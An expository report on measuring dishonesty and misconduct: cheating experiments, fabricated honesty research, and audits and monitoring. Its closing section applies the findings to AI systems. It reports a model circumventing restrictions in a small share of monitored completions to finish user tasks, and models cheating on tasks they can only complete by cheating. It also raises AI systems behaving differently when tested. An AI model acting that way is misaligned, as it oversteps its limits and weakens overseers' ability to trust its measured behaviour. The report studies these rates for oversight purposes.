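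The 67 bankers in the control group reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with complete honesty. The 61 bankers who had been reminded of their job by the questions reported winning 58.2%, about 50 more wins than expected from 610 fair tosses. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of this group cheated. Reminding 133 employees in other industries of their jobs had no significant effect, and neither did asking 222 students about banking. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakens bankers' honesty.

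Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the reminded bankers may instead have been behaving as their profession requires, and that the design can't distinguish this from dishonesty. The questions may also have reminded them of the popular image of bankers rather than the norms of their own workplace. Members of the public expected bankers to claim to win 64% of the time, more than they expected of prison inmates.

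Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They kept the ten tosses and the job questions but lowered the maximum prize from about $200 to $140. They also changed the survey's stated topic from wellbeing to professional norms and attitudes. Reminding bankers of their job had no significant effect in either region.

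Minor changes in the design probably don't explain the different result. The reminder seems to have worked in the Asia-Pacific sample, because bankers who received it completed more word puzzles with banking terms. It did not have this effect in the Middle East, but this may be due to a flaw in the puzzles. Bankers there often wrote "cooker", a local word for a stove, where the researchers expected "broker". About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they knew of such research, but the reminder also had no significant effect on those who did not.

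The teams disagreed mainly about which banks had taken part. Rahwan's team had approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two agreed, both commercial banks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to let researchers in, Ritter reports in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019). The bank Cohn's team had studied did trading and investment business and had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. They added that they had never meant to imply that all banks had a problematic culture. Rahwan and colleagues also considered it possible that only "ethical" banks had volunteered.

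The replication seriously weakens the claim about banking in general, since a sample of 620 was large enough to detect an effect of the original size. It doesn't show whether the original bank had a bad culture, but the original finding rests on only 61 reminded employees and could be partly luck. The 25 refusals also matter for base rates, because experiments on professionals will tend to underestimate cheating if employers with something to hide keep researchers out.

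Neither study suggests that bankers are unusually dishonest. Rahwan and colleagues' Asia-Pacific bankers claimed roughly 5.3 to 5.4 wins in ten tosses, whether or not they were reminded of their job, so they misreported about 6% to 8% of their losing tosses. In the original study, the figure was about 3% in the control group and 16% in the reminded group. The average in Gerlach and colleagues' coin-flip experiments was 31%. But people cheat less in coin-flip tasks online than in laboratories, so the setting may explain much of the difference.

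### Public servants and conduct outside the laboratory

Two of the die-roll studies in Abeler and colleagues' meta-analysis had opposite results on how cheating relates to interest in public service. Hanna and Wang tested 826 people in India, including students and government nurses, and found that students who appeared to cheat more were more interested in working for the government. Barfort and colleagues tested 862 people in Denmark and found that more honest people preferred public service. One plausible reason is that a government job offers more illicit income in a country where corruption is common. Whatever the reason, a cheating rate for officials in one country is a poor estimate of the rate in another.

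Hanna and Wang also found that nurses who appeared to cheat more were absent from work more often. Abeler and colleagues cite this study and five others as evidence that cheating in these tasks correlates well with cheating elsewhere. Dai and colleagues found that dishonesty in an experiment correlated with fare-dodging on public transport among 384 people in France. Potters and Stoop found that it correlated with keeping an unearned payment among 102 people in the Netherlands.

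The link between a country's corruption and its citizens' behaviour in these tasks is less consistent. Gerlach and colleagues cite two large international comparisons. National corruption predicted dishonest reports in the one that used die rolls, but not in the one that used coin flips.

Even if cheating in experiments reliably correlated with misconduct at work, the two rates would not have to be equal. Suppose that 30% of a profession would cheat in a coin-flip task, that 2% of these people commit misconduct in a given year, and that 1% of the others do. The people who cheat in the task would have twice the risk of the others, but the profession's yearly misconduct rate would be 1.3%, and 98% of those who cheat in the task would commit no misconduct that year.

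### Why a 30% cheating rate is not a misconduct rate

Applying the experimental rate directly to a profession gives implausibly high rates of misconduct. If financial advisers had an independent 30% chance of cheating at each opportunity, only 3% would get through ten opportunities without cheating (0.7^10). If instead the same 30% of advisers cheated every time and the rest never did, the share of offenders would still be at least twice the 3% to 15% roughly estimated from their records.

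The conditions of the experiments explain much of this gap. The experimenter sets up the temptation, makes detection impossible and attaches no penalty to lying. A participant who claims an extra $2 from a university's research budget harms nobody in particular and breaks no professional rule. Some participants may regard exaggeration as part of the game. An adviser who forges a client's signature harms someone he knows, leaves evidence and risks his career. He has also passed background checks, and his employer has probably already dismissed some of his less honest colleagues.

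The 30% isn't a safe upper limit for professionals either. The stakes in these experiments rarely exceeded $50, whereas the median fraud in ACFE's survey cost an employer $104,000, about 2,000 times as much. Someone who wouldn't lie about a coin toss might still steal enough to pay off a mortgage. Serious misconduct can also develop over months, as debts mount or a small false entry requires a larger one to conceal it, which a ten-minute task can't reproduce.

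Changing one condition of an experiment can greatly change the cheating rate. In Höglinger and Jann's dice games, it fell from 25% to about 5% when a computer recorded the roll.

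## Fabricated data and failed replications in honesty research

At least one famous study of honesty used fabricated data. Harvard revoked the tenure of a leading researcher in the field after finding that she committed research misconduct, which she denies. Other well-known results have failed to replicate. These problems badly weaken several claims about how to make people more honest, but they have much less effect on estimates of how many people cheat.

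### Signing at the top of a form

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lie less if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form instead of afterwards. They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a US car insurer.

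In the laboratory, participants solved number puzzles and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. The researchers secretly knew how many puzzles each person had solved. In the field experiment, customers reported their cars' odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed at the bottom. Low mileage usually means a cheaper policy, so the higher figures suggested more honest reporting.

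Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried to apply it. Three researchers, including Bazerman, then found that signing first did not reduce cheating in their own experiments, and they invited the rest of the original team to help repeat the first laboratory study. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no effect in any of six experiments, which had 5,794 participants in total. In the direct replication, which had 1,235 participants, the two groups' claims differed by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the original. The new sample had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

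Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. Customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had an average of 75,035 miles on their odometers, against 59,693 in the other group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1,700 miles in a sample of that size. They suspected that the insurer had not assigned customers at random, and posted the data online.

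### The car-mileage data

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much worse problem. In 2021 they set out the evidence on Data Colada, a blog run by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. There were four anomalies:

- **Mileage.** Customers' mileage between the two odometer readings was spread evenly from 0 to 50,000. For the first car on each policy, 1,313 customers had driven 40,000 to 45,000 miles, 1,339 had driven 45,000 to 50,000, and nobody had driven further. Real mileage bunches around a typical value and tails off.
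- **Rounding.** People often round large numbers, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. The readings from the experiment did so no more often than chance would produce.
- **Duplicates.** Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria, with exactly 6,744 in each. The Calibri records had near-copies in Cambria. For example, each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a Cambria "twin" whose four readings were all higher, by less than 1,000 miles.
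- **Rounding by font.** The earlier readings in Calibri included many round numbers, but those in Cambria did not.

The simplest explanation is that someone copied the records of half the customers, adding a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, and then invented all the later readings by adding random numbers of up to 50,000 to the earlier ones. Those larger numbers would average about 25,000. Kristal and colleagues report averages of 23,671 and 26,098 miles for the two groups, and the midpoint is 24,885.

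The file doesn't show who fabricated the data. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, The Hartford, so the bloggers listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. The file's properties list Ariely as its creator. In February 2011 he emailed Mazar a version that already had the two fonts and the same mileages, but the effect ran in the wrong direction. When Mazar asked about this, Ariely replied that he had accidentally switched the labels while renaming the conditions, and she swapped them back. The email shows that the data had been fabricated by early 2011, but Ariely could have sent the file without knowing this.

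Ariely denies fabricating the data and says they came from the insurer, The Hartford. The company told the US broadcaster NPR in 2023 that someone had substantially changed its data after it supplied them. In 2024, Ariely said that an investigation by his employer, Duke University, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data. Ariely's and the company's accounts conflict, and neither identifies the person responsible.

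Nobody on the original team has publicly defended the field data. One co-author, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, was "completely convinced" that the data were fraudulent. He said that in July 2021 he, Shu and Gino had asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on 13 September, according to a note by Mazar in Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, which is part of an audit in which Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from.

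### The findings against Francesca Gino

The retracted paper came under suspicion again in June 2023, when Data Colada's *Clusterfake* alleged fraud in its first laboratory experiment, which Kristal and colleagues had failed to replicate. This was the first of four posts on papers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 co-authored by Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied why people lie. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) write in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* that, as far as they know, none of her co-authors helped collect the data in question.

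The bloggers had taken their evidence to Harvard in 2021. A faculty committee held Gino responsible for research misconduct and recommended dismissing her, Isaac reported in The Harvard Crimson after a judge unsealed the committee's report of nearly 1,300 pages. For the 2020 paper, a forensic firm hired by Harvard compared the data behind the published result with a file from Gino's account at a survey company. Simmons (2024) argues in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that the differences match the alterations his team had deduced from the published file alone. Gino was suing him when he wrote this.

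Gino has denied misconduct throughout. In August 2023 she sued Harvard, her dean and the bloggers for $25 million (Shin, *Dishonesty expert accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*, 2023). Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). In a statement, she called Harvard's conclusion "so clearly wrong" (Poets & Quants, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*, 2025).

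*Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) and *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) describe the rulings in Gino's lawsuit, which are easy to misread.

| Decision | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Business school committee's report | Gino was responsible for research misconduct, in the committee's judgement | Gino disputes the evidence and the procedure |
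| Harvard's revocation of tenure, 2025 | Her conduct met the university's test of "grave misconduct or neglect of duty" | Gino says Harvard never proved this |
| Court's dismissal of her defamation claims, 2024 | As a public figure she had to show malice, and had not | Whether the allegations were true |
| Court's ruling on her eight remaining claims, November 2026 | No reasonable jury could find that Harvard acted dishonestly or without a reasonable basis in revoking her tenure | Whether she committed misconduct |

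Later in November, Gino asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim, breach of contract. According to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026), she argues that he deferred too much to Harvard, whose own rules require "clear and convincing evidence" of research misconduct. She also argues that three of the four papers were too old to investigate. Harvard generally has a six-year limit, but it treated those papers as eligible because she had cited them more recently. For the 2020 paper, she says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that its own forensic expert disagreed with.

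Harvard has a counterclaim against Gino for defamation, which was still pending at the end of November. In October 2023 she published a post saying that Harvard had investigated the wrong dataset and that she had found the correct one. Harvard alleges that she fabricated that file. According to the report of Harvard's forensic expert, summarised in *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026), a 2021 copy of her laptop contained a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents. The disputed file appeared only in a 2024 copy. Computer logs indicate that someone copied it from a USB drive in September 2023, eight days before her post, and the expert concluded that someone had backdated it to 2010. Gino later removed the post but has not withdrawn the claim. Simonsohn is another of the bloggers she sued. The court has not ruled on the file, and is also expected to hold a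 hearing on Harvard's allegation that she destroyed evidence.

### The Ten Commandments study

Small samples often produce large effects by chance, so a failed replication isn't evidence of fraud. In a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 229 students attempted a matrix task with 20 number grids. Some tore out the page and reported their own scores, which made it possible to cheat. In this group, students who had first listed ten books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, while those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77, about the same as students who could not cheat.

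*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 5,786 students in 25 laboratories, using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covers 4,674 students in the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria. When students could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* solved grids than those who had listed books (95% interval −0.09 to 0.31). Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance, and students' religiousness made no significant difference.

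The replication is weaker evidence against moral reminders in general, because students hardly cheated even without one. Those who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, about 1% of the possible gain, compared with 7% in the original. The incentive was small, since only two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each grid. In a group of 200, claiming one extra grid was worth 10 cents on average.

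### Honesty oaths

The evidence for honesty oaths is better. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross as tax. The researchers knew each person's actual earnings.

Without an oath, 31.3% of participants under-reported their income. The rate was lower with each of the 21 oaths, averaging about 25%. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income that people declared. The most effective was a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", which reduced the under-reporting rate to 18.5%. A vaguer promise to be honest "in this study" reduced it only to 27.5%.

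The best of 21 results is probably partly luck. After adjusting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues put the effect of the most successful oath at 0.17 standard deviations and the average for all the oaths at 0.09. Both are well below the 0.27 that an earlier meta-analysis found, though that estimate fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias. The study later appeared in a journal as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025).

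Ariely and Mazar are among its many co-authors, but Zickfeld handled and analysed the data. Earlier experiments without Ariely, Mazar or Gino also found that oaths reduce dishonesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered studies with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico. An oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (95% interval 12% to 28%). The evidence for larger effects is weaker. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, but the result was not significant at the 5% level.

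These results are compatible with the failure of signing first. Kristal and colleagues compared a declaration at the top of a form with the same declaration at the bottom, whereas the oath studies compared an oath with no oath. Promising to be honest may help a little even if the position of the declaration makes no difference.

| Intervention | Early result | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Signing at the top instead of the bottom | 1.05 standard deviations (101 people, three conditions) | 0.04, not significant (1,235 people) |
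| Recalling the Ten Commandments | 1.45 fewer grids claimed (229 people) | 0.11 more, not significant (4,674 people) |
| Honesty oath instead of none | 0.27 standard deviations (meta-analysis of 124 effects) | 0.09 on average (21,506 people) |

### How far suspect papers affect cheating rates

Fabricated data can distort findings about whether an intervention reduces cheating more easily than pooled estimates of how common cheating is. An intervention study measures the difference between two groups, which a fabricator can create by altering a few dozen answers. A pooled rate combines the levels of cheating found in hundreds of studies, most of them by people with no connection to these cases.

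Some of the suspect data could not have affected estimates of how often people cheat. Nobody knew the true mileage of the insurer's customers, so the field experiment did not show how many of them lied. The first laboratory experiment in the same paper measured cheating, but its 101 participants would make up only 0.2% of the 44,050 in Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis.

More of Gino's or Ariely's experiments could be unreliable, so it is worth testing a harsher assumption. If a share *s* of the participants came from false studies with a cheating rate of *f*, the rate among the rest would be:

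corrected rate = (pooled rate − *s* × *f*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

About 40% of the people in Gerlach and colleagues' data lied. If 5% of the participants came from fabricated studies that reported a 70% lying rate, removing them would reduce the pooled rate to 38.4%. If 10% came from fabricated studies with a rate of 80%, it would fall to 35.6%. A real meta-analysis weights studies in a more complicated way, but the effect should be of a similar size. It might be smaller, because someone inventing a successful intervention needs a low cheating rate in one group as well as a high rate in the other.

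The co-authors' audit can't establish the true value of *s*. It records whether Gino was involved in collecting the data for each study, as *Living #24*, the Many Co-Authors page on the Kristal paper, shows. Her involvement wouldn't make a study false, and the audit doesn't cover papers that Ariely wrote without her.

Newer experiments provide a better check. In the 2024 study, 31.3% of people who took no oath cheated, which is close to the rates in earlier coin-flip experiments, although the tasks differ. In the experiments by Kristal and colleagues, cheating in the control groups ranged from 23% to 56%. Gino co-authored that paper, but the 23% comes from an experiment that Kristal, Whillans and Bazerman began before she joined the project.

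Both the signing-first and Ten Commandments studies used matrix tasks, and the average for those tasks deserves less confidence. Gerlach and colleagues put it at 17% of the possible gain, far more than the 1% or so in the Ten Commandments replication. Low stakes may explain much of that difference. Abeler and colleagues' estimate excludes matrix tasks, so this problem doesn't affect it.

### Why these cases give no rate of misconduct

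Fabricating data is serious professional misconduct, whoever did it, but these cases are weak evidence of how common misconduct is among honesty researchers. They attracted attention because the research was about honesty and the people involved were famous. Nobody has checked a random sample of papers in the field or counted how many researchers had the opportunity to fabricate data. Choosing this field because of its scandals would also inflate any estimated rate, as choosing the Bangor submarine base because of its murders did.

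Harvard's finding adds one person to a count of researchers whom an institution has found responsible for misconduct. That count would omit the mileage data case because no offender has been identified, even though hardly anyone disputes that the data were fabricated.

Detection depended heavily on access to the data. The mileage study remained in the literature for nine years, and the anonymous researchers found the fabrication only after Kristal and colleagues posted its data. Many leading economics journals already require authors to post their raw data.

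## How audits, monitoring and penalties change the rates

Checking on people usually reduces misconduct, but the size of the reduction depends on what happens to offenders. In field studies, audits and electronic monitoring cut theft and corruption by 8% to about 30%. When New York gained the power to punish diplomats for unpaid parking violations, the violations almost stopped. The rate of misconduct under supervision is therefore a poor guide to what people would do without it.

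### The deterrence model

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, in which a self-interested person offends when:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an employee could make $500 from a false expense claim, and losing his job would cost him $20,000. If the employer catches 1% of false claims and dismisses everyone it catches, the expected penalty is $200, so cheating is profitable. If it catches 5%, the expected penalty rises to $1,000 and cheating is no longer profitable. The break-even rate is 2.5%, or 5% if the employer dismisses only half of those it catches.

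In this model, harsher penalties can replace frequent checks. A penalty worth $100,000 would deter the same employee even if the employer caught only 1% of false claims.

On a rival view, most people obey rules for other reasons. They think stealing is wrong, or they want to see themselves as honest. The model can include this as a personal cost of offending:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty + personal cost

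When nobody checks, offenders have no chance of being caught, and people will offend only if the gain outweighs their own reluctance. This fits the experiments in which many people told the truth even though nobody could detect a lie.

The two views predict different responses to monitoring. If 1,000 employees without scruples all face the $500 temptation, all of them cheat if the employer catches fewer than 2.5% of false claims, and none do if it catches more. If 700 of them would need more than $500 to overcome their scruples, at most 300 ever cheat, and better checks can deter only those 300.

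### Certain audits with uncertain penalties

The best field experiment on audits is Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), which covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Olken randomly selected some of the villages and told them, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come.

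Engineers later dug core samples from the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken built test roads to find out how much material normally goes to waste, then compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with the village's accounts.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. That is a difference of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 17 points. Including smaller works built alongside the road raises the difference to 9.1 points, which is significant at the 5% level. However, one way of adjusting for differences between areas lowers the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points. The audits probably reduced theft, but the size of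 the reduction is uncertain.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because punishment remained uncertain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of their findings were about procedure. In 38% of villages, for example, the team had not followed the purchasing rules, and in 17% it was missing some receipts. Such findings are suspicious but don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. If one audit in 50 led to a serious penalty, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% would raise the chance of punishment from 0.08% to only 2%.

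The auditors also read their results aloud at an open village meeting, so a village head who wanted another term had more to lose. Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the head faced re-election within two years. This fits the deterrence model, in which the same audit deters more when the penalty is heavier, although an estimate for a subgroup is less reliable than the overall result.

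Monitoring by villagers worked less well. In some villages, Olken had hundreds of invitations delivered to the meetings where the team accounted for its spending. In others, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither approach significantly reduced total missing spending. The invitations reduced the share of wages that went missing by 14 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because labourers came to defend their own pay. They had no such effect on materials, which made up about two-thirds of the cost. Each villager lost little when materials were stolen.

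Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made future legal action 20% more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing elections. The effect is smaller than in Indonesia, but the two studies measure different things. The Indonesian officials knew that auditors would check the specific project, whereas the Brazilian officials knew only from experience that an audit could happen.

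### Monitoring restaurant and call-centre staff

Restaurant servers can steal cash in several ways. In one, known as the wagon wheel, a customer pays cash for a drink, and the server uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of another customer who ordered the same thing. The server then keeps one of the two payments. NCR, which supplies restaurants with sales systems, developed software that looks for such patterns and reports them to managers each week.

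*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted NCR's theft-monitoring software between 2010 and 2012. NCR also ran the software on the restaurants' older sales records, which revealed thefts that managers had not known about at the time. The software flags only thefts too blatant for a server to explain away. These averaged $108 a week per restaurant, and managers believed that the real losses were considerably larger.

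After managers began to receive the reports, flagged theft fell by about $23 a week, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Some restaurants had less than three months of data, so part of that growth may come from a change in which restaurants were compared. The vendor's installation schedule, not random assignment, determined when each restaurant got the software, but the dates had little connection with earlier theft.

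Most of the improvement came from existing staff. When Pierce and colleagues compared the same workers before and after the software arrived, they found almost the same fall in theft as when they compared whole restaurants. Managers seldom dismissed the workers it flagged, because they made up a large share of the staff and replacements were expensive to train. Most managers seem to have just let staff know that the restaurant now had the software.

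The 2013 draft concluded that employee misconduct is "primarily a result of managerial policies" rather than of differences in ethics. The published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), says more cautiously that misconduct is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics. The later wording fits the evidence better because more than three-quarters of flagged theft continued.

The 22% fall in flagged theft may still understate the fall in all theft. Restaurants' revenue rose by $2,975 a week (7%), more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. Pierce and colleagues mainly attribute this to servers who could no longer steal working harder for tips, which rose slightly as a share of the bill. But some of the extra revenue could be money that servers had previously stolen without triggering the software. The restaurants also began ranking servers by productivity at the same time, which might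 explain part of the rise, but sales also rose among bartenders, who were not ranked.

In an experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002), staff at a telephone fundraising company could claim donations that nobody had promised, and the researchers varied how often the company appeared to check. Some employees made more false claims when checks seemed rarer, as the deterrence model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them.

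### Diplomats and Danish taxpayers

Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats at the United Nations ignore parking fines in New York. NBER's *Why Some Diplomats Park Illegally* puts the number who benefited at about 1,700 consular staff from 146 countries, plus their families. The city still recorded their violations, so they faced detection without penalty.

In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used diplomats' parking records to study how officials behave when only their own norms restrain them. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid violations, even though all of them parked in the same city under the same rules. In 2002 the authorities gained the right to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel conclude that norms and enforcement both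 matter.

The 98% probably overstates the change in how diplomats parked, since some may have kept parking illegally but started paying the fines. Illegal parking is also a minor breach that many people have few scruples about. A penalty is likely to make less difference to conduct that most people would avoid anyway.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied tax evasion in a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

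Danish employers and banks report much of people's income directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who understates it contradicts a record the authority already holds. Auditors found almost no evasion on this kind of income but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, where there was little evasion to deter.

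People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from other taxpayers in more than their opportunity to evade. Still, Kleven and colleagues' results suggest that Denmark's overall evasion rate is modest largely because third parties report so much of the country's income. Danes declare 98% or 99% of their income overall, but that figure would be a very poor estimate for a plumber paid in cash.

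### How many people stay honest anyway

The restaurant data give a rough idea of how many people don't steal even when their managers can't easily find out. Pierce and colleagues studied 22,150 servers and bartenders. The software flagged 4,034 servers for thefts committed before their restaurant adopted it, leaving 82% with no flagged theft before monitoring began. Servers had no flagged theft in 86.7% of the weeks they worked, counting weeks before and after adoption.

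Both figures are too high as estimates of honesty. The software misses theft that is less obvious. Also, some of the 22,150 joined after their restaurant had adopted it, so they could not have been among the 4,034. In experiments where lying was undetectable, between half and three-quarters of those who could gain by lying were honest, and the true share of honest restaurant servers could well be in that range too.

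In the call-centre study, employees who did not change their behaviour when the rate of checking changed were not necessarily honest, because a person who makes false claims at every opportunity would not change either. The amount of money missing in the Indonesian study doesn't show how many officials were dishonest.

### Displaced misconduct and resentment

People who can no longer get away with one kind of misconduct may turn to another. In Java, the auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check who had worked on it. Villagers related to a local government official were eight percentage points more likely to have a household member in paid work on the project if their village was certain to be audited. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. These effects are large, given that only 30% of households overall had someone working on the road.

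Two findings suggest that officials did not hire relatives because they trusted them to do a better job. The audits had no significant effect on how often well-connected villagers got work, although one would expect officials to favour them too if trust were the reason. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, but it means that the fall in missing money may overstate the fall in corruption.

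Misconduct can also move to another employer. Servers with previously flagged thefts became more likely to leave once their restaurant had the software. They were no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a new theft appeared in the reports, which suggests that they resigned rather than being fired. Pierce and colleagues suspect that some went to restaurants where stealing was easier, much as high-risk brokers left FINRA's register and continued selling insurance. If so, theft would have fallen less across the industry than in the monitored restaurants. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the servers who stayed took more food and drink home.

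Monitoring one part of a job doesn't always lead people to neglect the others. Pierce and colleagues cite a study by Duflo and colleagues (2012) in which monitoring teachers' attendance had no such effect.

Monitoring could in theory backfire if it made staff feel distrusted and weakened their scruples. In the model above, misconduct would rise if their reluctance to offend fell by more than the expected penalty rose. Some restaurant managers avoided confronting the servers whom the software had identified because they feared resentment. Backfiring is also plausible because employees' responses to checks in the call-centre experiment were related to their opinion of the company. But none of these field studies found that closer monitoring increased misconduct overall, so the evidence for backfiring is weaker than the evidence for displacement.

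### Supervised and unsupervised rates

An observed rate of misconduct depends on both the people and the institution they work in. For example, the 0.6% of financial advisers who receive a misconduct disclosure in a year is a rate for advisers who have compliance departments, a regulator and clients who can complain. The same advisers would behave differently without these checks. The supervised rate is how often people offend under the normal checks of their job, and the unsupervised rate is how often they would offend if they expected no checks and no penalty.

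| Setting | What changed | Fall in misconduct | Rate before ÷ rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian municipalities | A past audit | 8% | 1.1 |
| US restaurants | Weekly theft reports to managers | 22% | 1.3 |
| Indonesian road projects | Chance of an audit raised from 4% to 100% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Online dice games | A computer recorded the roll | About 80% | 5 |
| UN diplomats in New York | The city could confiscate number plates | About 98% | About 50 |

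The ratios for Brazil, Indonesia and the restaurants measure how far misconduct falls when an institution adds to its existing checks, not how supervised and unsupervised rates compare. Each place already had some supervision. The Javanese teams had to present their accounts at public meetings before receiving the next instalment of money, and restaurant managers could watch their staff. Removing the existing checks could easily have a larger effect, especially if they already deter the people who are easiest to deter.

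The studies of dice games and diplomats come closer to showing what people do without supervision, but the stakes were low and the offences minor. For serious misconduct at work, a reasonable guess is that the unsupervised rate is between 1.3 and 5 times the supervised rate. If 2% of a workforce offends each year under normal supervision, between 2.6% and 10% would do so without it. The upper figure is more plausible for tempting offences that few people have strong scruples about, such as padding expenses, and the lower figure for acts that most people would find repugnant even if no one was watching.

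The difference between supervised and unsupervised misconduct rates also matters when comparing people with AI systems, which may behave differently when told they are being tested. The natural comparison is with supervised people if somebody checks the system's work, and with unsupervised people if it works alone.

Official records can't show how often people would offend without supervision, and the recorded rate may even fall when the true rate rises. Suppose 2% of a profession offends each year and the regulator detects and proves half the cases, so the recorded rate is 1%. If budget cuts then reduced the share of cases proved to a tenth, and twice as many people offended as a result, the true rate would rise to 4% while the recorded rate fell to 0.4%.

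## Measured misbehaviour rates of AI systems

Published rates of misbehaviour by AI systems range from eight incidents per billion records to 100% of a model's attempts at a set of tasks, mostly because the settings differ. Developers who monitor ordinary work find few cases because such work seldom gives a model a reason to break a rule. Researchers find many when they set tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. This section uses the looser term "misbehaviour" instead of "misconduct" because most of these studies record what a model did without establishing whether it knew it was breaking a rule.

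### Monitoring of real work

AI developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms: Fable, for general use, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is for vetted customers. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its internal traffic found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses or steps). It did so to carry out the task the user had set. Some other kinds of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.001% of completions, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious acts. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also put the rate of circumvention below 0.01% and called it comparable to that of Mythos 5.

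These figures are upper limits, so the true rate of flagged cases could be one in 11,000 completions or one in 90,000. The traffic also comes from inside Anthropic and includes test transcripts, so it may not reflect how the model behaves for the public. A single task can also take many completions. If a task takes 100 completions and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a circumvention, about 1% of such tasks will contain at least one.

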